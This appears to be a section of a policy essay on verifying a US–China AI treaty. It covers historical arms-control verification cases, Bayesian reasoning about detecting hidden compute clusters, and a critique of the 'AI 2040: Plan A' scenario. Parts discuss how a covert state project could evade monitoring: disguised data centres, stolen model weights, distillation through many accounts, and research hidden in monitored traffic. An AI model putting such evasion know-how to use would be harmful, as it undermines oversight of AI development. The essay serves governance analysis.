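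US law requires officials judging whether a treaty is verifiable to assume that the other side will use every method of concealment the treaty doesn't expressly forbid. An AI treaty could therefore forbid some methods, such as disguising cooling equipment or running a large generator without registering it. Each side could then object to the other's use of these methods without having to prove what was being hidden.

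Setting the standard too low is also risky. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warns that a government that wrongly believes a threat is gone is unlikely to develop other tools against it. A rival that trusted a poor search might neglect its defences against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, even though those defences would protect it whether or not Tarn was cheating.

### What earlier inspectors found and missed

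*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear treaties. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier, weaker systems missed important violations.

The most influential verification failure was in Iraq. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and the accounts were in order. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in places it had not declared, including buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre that the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors could check that the declaration was correct but had little power to find out whether it was complete.

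After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they uncovered the programme with help from defectors and seized documents. Doubts about what remained lasted until the 2003 war. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states declare more and inspectors can visit more places. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency now compares what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. It draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

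Some of the agency's methods would transfer to AI. Krawec examined 24 of its tools and thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of model releases, patents and chip shipments without asking anyone's permission. Data centres could be required to list all their hardware only once a body had the power to demand it. The agency's use of physical evidence would not transfer. Uranium enrichment sheds microscopic particles that inspectors can pick up on a cotton cloth years later, but once Tarn has wiped a chip, nobody can tell from the chip whether it trained a secret model.

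South Africa is the best precedent for checking that a declaration is complete. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed them in March 1993. The IAEA had to establish whether the enriched uranium South Africa had declared was all it had ever made. Inspectors worked out the enrichment plant's past output from its operating records, interviewed former staff and visited the sites of the weapons programme, including test shafts in the Kalahari. They found no sign that anything was missing.

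Verification worked in South Africa because the government wanted the world to believe it and because uranium can be counted. A state can account for chips in much the same way, since they are also physical objects and come from a small number of factories, but it can't account for models this way. If a state gave up a secret model, inspectors could watch it erase the weights, but they couldn't establish that no engineer had kept a copy on a portable drive.

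The Soviet biological weapons programme had no such bottleneck. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, then expanded its secret work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Much of this work took place at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation whose equipment could also have made vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about that explanation for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

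Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme by then, so it is unsafe to assume that somebody will always talk. The closest parallel in AI is secret research on algorithms, which also looks like legitimate work.

Syria's case shows that a false declaration can stand for years even with inspectors in the country. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could weigh those chemicals and watch their destruction, but it could not confirm that Syria had declared everything. Its experts spent the next decade questioning gaps in the declaration, which Syria amended repeatedly. OPCW investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017.

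The government fell on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that the old government had declared. Within months of the change of government, OPCW teams began investigating what inspectors had been unable to see for eleven years, visiting suspected sites, taking samples and collecting documents.

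In all four countries, the fuller picture came after a military defeat, a defection, a change of policy or the fall of a government. The United States and China cannot plan a treaty around any of these. Baker draws a more practical lesson from the nuclear record, where the strongest verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Governments could start with an incomplete system for AI, as long as it gives inspectors legal powers that governments can expand quickly after a scare like the one in Iraq.

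### What a search can tell the rival

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that Tarn has a hidden project large enough to matter. The rival's search would detect such a project 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were none. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical countries in Tarn's position.

| | Alarm | Nothing found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
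| Hidden project | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No hidden project | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The search finds nothing in 875 countries, 20 of which have a hidden project, so an empty search lowers the probability that a country has one from 10% to about 2%. It raises an alarm in 125 countries, 80 of which have a project, so an alarm increases the probability to 64%. More than a third of the alarms are false, even though the search raises an alarm in only one in twenty countries without a project, because there are nine times as many countries without a project as with one.

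The results also depend on what each government believed beforehand.

| Probability before the search | After an empty search | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 2% | 64% |
| 50% | 17% | 94% |

A government that already thinks there is a 50% chance Tarn is cheating will take the alarm as near proof, while an ally that started at 1% will still think Tarn is probably innocent after the same alarm. Both conclusions are reasonable, so an alarm that convinces intelligence officials in one capital may fail to convince anyone elsewhere.

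A second search helps if it can find what the first one missed. If it uses an independent method of the same quality and also finds nothing, the probability of a hidden cluster would fall from 2% to about 0.5%. If the rival repeats the satellite survey and Tarn's cluster is inside a smelter, the second survey will miss it for the same reason, and the probability will stay near 2%.

The 80% is the weakest number in the calculation, since nobody has measured how well states can find clusters that other states have tried to hide. A government could get a rough figure by hiding clusters in its own country and asking a separate team of analysts to find them. If the team found 16 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. A search that found nothing would then leave a probability of about 1% to 5% that a hidden cluster exists. The exercise would also overstate the detection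 rate if Tarn's engineers were better at hiding clusters than the rival's.

### What to do with an ambiguous finding

A 64% chance of cheating warrants further investigation but does not justify ending a treaty. Suppose the alarm came from a warehouse with a steady 10-megawatt supply, and Tarn says the warehouse is a bitcoin mine. Bitcoin machines use specialised chips that cannot train a language model, so an inspector who gets inside can check Tarn's explanation. Inspectors should choose follow-up checks like this one, where the result depends on whether the country is telling the truth.

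If the rival can't get inside, it can try another independent method. A second alarm from a method as good as the first would raise the probability of a hidden system from 64% to 97%. If the second method found nothing, the probability would fall to 27%, which is still well above the 10% the rival started with and too high to rule out a hidden system.

How probable a hidden project must be before the rival acts should depend on the harm of acting wrongly compared with the harm of failing to act. If ignoring a real project would be nine times as bad as responding to an imaginary one, the rival should respond whenever the probability is above 10%. Requesting an explanation does very little harm, so a weak signal justifies it. Leaving the treaty gives up the benefits of mutual restraint, so it should require evidence much closer to proof. The parties could agree in advance which kinds of evidence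 entitle them to which of these steps, so that they don't have to negotiate this during a dispute.

They would still need people to judge whether Tarn had complied. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that decision "at the political level", where officials may find or overlook a violation for reasons unrelated to the data. An international body could at least publish its own conclusion alongside theirs. The IAEA does this with graded wording. For some states it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use, while for states with an Additional Protocol in force it may be able to conclude this about all nuclear material. An AI inspectorate could similarly report that Tarn's declared chips were in order but that it could not yet vouch for the rest.

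Disputes also need a deadline. The United States raised concerns in 2013 that Russia was breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and Russia repeatedly denied it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission for such complaints in October 2016 and released the Russian name of the missile in question only in late 2017. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could carry out seven runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in those six years. An AI treaty might give the accused state, say, 30 days to resolve a finding about a site that size, after which the other side could suspend some of its own obligations without leaving the treaty.

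### The argument in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, makes the most detailed case that a treaty can survive with some chips still hidden. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, but they think a delay could give the world time to prepare.

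Scott Alexander, who helped write some of the scenario, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It has five steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, and all are in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two.
2. They find about 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records lead to many of the others.
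3. They move those chips to licensed data centres that both sides monitor, with technology that would take one or two years to get ready.
4. Each side assumes that the other has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. With so little computing, this would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce a decisive advantage.
5. Before then, the open programme uses very capable but closely guarded AI systems to work out how to build safe ones.

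The plan applies the Cold War standard of timely detection in an unusual way. The rival does not have to find the last chips quickly if those chips cannot do decisive harm for ten years. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's single figure of 1.5% is just above that range. If the uncertainty is even on both sides, there is a one in ten chance that the true share is larger than 1.4%.

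The percentage is a share of the whole world's computing, but Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. If China owned a tenth of the world's computing, a hidden 1.4% of the world's total would be 14% of China's. Alexander's figure would therefore lead an American official to think the inventory was far more complete than the supplement implies.

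The absolute numbers are also large. AI Futures Project assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.4% would be 2.8 million. The scenario's covert Chinese project has about 500,000, or 0.25%. The supplement's median estimate was 1.5 million before accounting for the chance of detection. All of these are larger than any single hidden site considered so far, although the project could spread its chips over several sites. The figures may have changed since July, because the supplements have been revised several times. Timewell (2026), a Japanese consultancy, found updates as late as 23 September.

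### Why a decade might be too long an estimate

One reader of the scenario asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years when the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. AI Futures Project replied that computing power drives progress and the hidden project would have very little. Without the pause, about 100 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go into AI research. That is 200 times the hidden project's 500,000, so the project would need 200 years to repeat one year of that research if its methods never improved.

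Its methods would improve, though. Suppose that algorithms get *g* times more efficient each year, so that the same chips accomplish *g* times as much. After *T* years, the project has done as much as its chips would have done with the original methods in

(*gᵀ* − 1) / ln *g* years.

Setting this equal to 200 gives the first row of the table. The other rows use the larger estimates of hidden computing. This model is much cruder than the one in the supplement, but it shows which assumptions matter most.

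| Hidden H100-equivalents | No improvement | 1.5 times a year | 2 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 years | 11 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 million | 67 years | 8 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 2.8 million | 36 years | 7 years | 5 years | 3 years |

In this model, "north of a decade" holds only for the smallest project with slow algorithmic progress. The rate of that progress matters more than the number of chips. Finding more than 80% of the chips, which cuts the number from 2.8 million to 500,000, gives the rival two to four more years. Slowing algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 1.5x gives the rival about four to six more years.

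A real project would go more slowly because it would have few staff, some experiments need more chips at once than it has, and chips fail. Another reader understood that most chips break after about five years of use, and tracking of new chips would make replacements hard to get. If all 500,000 chips stopped working after exactly five years, the project would have done only about 22% of the necessary work with efficiency doubling every year, and would just finish with efficiency tripling every year.

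**Leaked algorithms** are the most serious objection, partly because AI 2040 requires companies to publish their research, which a covert project could then read. The requirement is meant to stop companies from hiding dangerous breakthroughs. The plan tries to limit the damage by getting most of its progress from additional chips, which don't leak, and by making secret discoveries unprofitable. Romeo Dean, who led the scenario's research on verification, has since said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

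Readers disagreed about how much a small project could do with the published ideas. One worried that researchers would find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. That seems to conflict with Barnett's finding that developers had used fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the innovations behind two recent models. Both could be true if the many ideas from small experiments account for little of the total gain, or pay off only in large training runs. If the 90% estimate is right, a hidden project will get much less out of the published research than the table assumes.

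**Stolen weights** would let the project skip training. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it could run more than 15,000 copies of a model like Tarn's assistant, at 32 H100-equivalents per copy. *Introducing Plan A* says the licensed data centres would have such slow outgoing connections that stealing a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for portable drives. But for a two-terabyte file to take 20 years, the connection could carry only about 3,200 bytes a second, or one 1,000-word answer every two seconds. That might be enough for a closed research centre, but a data centre that served the public would need a much faster connection and would have to rely on detecting a theft in progress.

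**Distillation**, training one model on another's answers, does not require theft. Under the plan, anyone can use the approved models, including the people running a secret project. A billion tokens of answers is about four gigabytes of text, which thousands of ordinary-looking accounts could collect over a few months. Providers could watch for suspicious patterns, but they would have to find a small number of dishonest customers among billions of honest ones.

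Theft and distillation would each bring the project close to the most capable model the treaty allows but not much past it, and the project must go further to gain a decisive advantage. Copying would still invalidate a calculation that starts the project from an older model. If copying replaced half of the work, the 200 years in the formula would become 100, and with efficiency doubling each year the project would finish in about six years instead of seven. If it replaced nine tenths, the project would take about four years.

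**Better chips** help a hidden project only if it can get them. As long as every new AI chip goes to a monitored building, the project has to work with its ageing stock. But ordinary computer chips also improve, and no one has proposed tracking all of those. One reader suggested that hardware and software each become 100 to 1,000 times better per decade. If so, a system that costs $1 billion to train today could cost a small fraction of that by the end of a long pause.

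**Work inside monitored buildings** could add to the hidden total. According to one reader, the plan acknowledges in a footnote that a cheater might hide research in the traffic that inspectors monitor. The reader also noted that the plan sets a precise target for how much computing to account for, but gives no comparable figure for how much hidden data the monitored channels could carry.

AI Futures Project expects the evidence to improve while the treaty is in force. In its scenario, both sides are very confident by 2040 that there is no covert project, because they have lie detectors and better ways to audit AI systems without exposing secrets. AI Futures Project is less sure about what would happen without these inventions, but thinks the two sides would probably still discover a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. Reliable lie detectors do not exist, so a treaty that began now should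 not count on them.

### How long counting chips could keep working

Chip-based verification works only while a dangerous system needs more chips than a state can hide. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Better algorithms bring that point closer by reducing the computing power a given capability requires. Training over slow connections and on consumer chips also brings it closer, because the work can then be done in smaller, more ordinary-looking buildings.

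Suppose the system the parties most fear would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train today, about 29 times as much as Tarn's base model. The table shows how many years of algorithmic progress would be needed before a hidden cluster running at 40% of full speed could train an equally capable system within one year.

| Hidden H100s | Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | 2 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
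| 100,000 | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 11 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 16 | 27 years | 16 years | 10 years |

Outsiders cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so counting chips would give assurance against this system for between two and eleven years. If the system needed ten times as much computing, the assurance would last about two to six years longer. Alexander thinks agreements that require no trust become impossible once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, and wants the plan to have served its purpose before "a few decades are up". If two servers with 16 H100s count as university-grade, that point is 10 to 27 years away in the table, but the search for larger hidden sites would have stopped working long before then.

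These figures assume a steady rate of progress. If AI systems are speeding up AI research as much as Amodei says, progress may be faster than even a tripling every year. Restrictions on research could slow progress, but they are harder to verify than limits on chips.

The assurance also lasts only as long as the inspections. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) reports that on-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, as planned, ten years after the two sides had destroyed the missiles. The treaty was meant to last indefinitely. After 2010 the United States became aware of Russia's new missile. An AI treaty could not end inspections on such a schedule, because a violation would take far fewer chips in the tenth year than in the first.

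How much a hidden system matters also depends on what everyone else has. One reader preferred a shutdown in which governments would also destroy the chip factories, so that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years if the treaty failed. AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 secret chips might bring a strategic advantage under such a shutdown, since the secret project could make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while nobody else advanced. The same chips would bring little advantage in Plan A, where the open programme keeps growing.

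Expanding the open programme's computing reduces what a hidden cluster can achieve while the treaty lasts, but it would also make the race faster if the treaty ended. Tom Davidson, another critic of the plan, compares the large stock of monitored chips to "dry tinder". If the treaty collapsed, both countries could switch all of those chips to the race at once.
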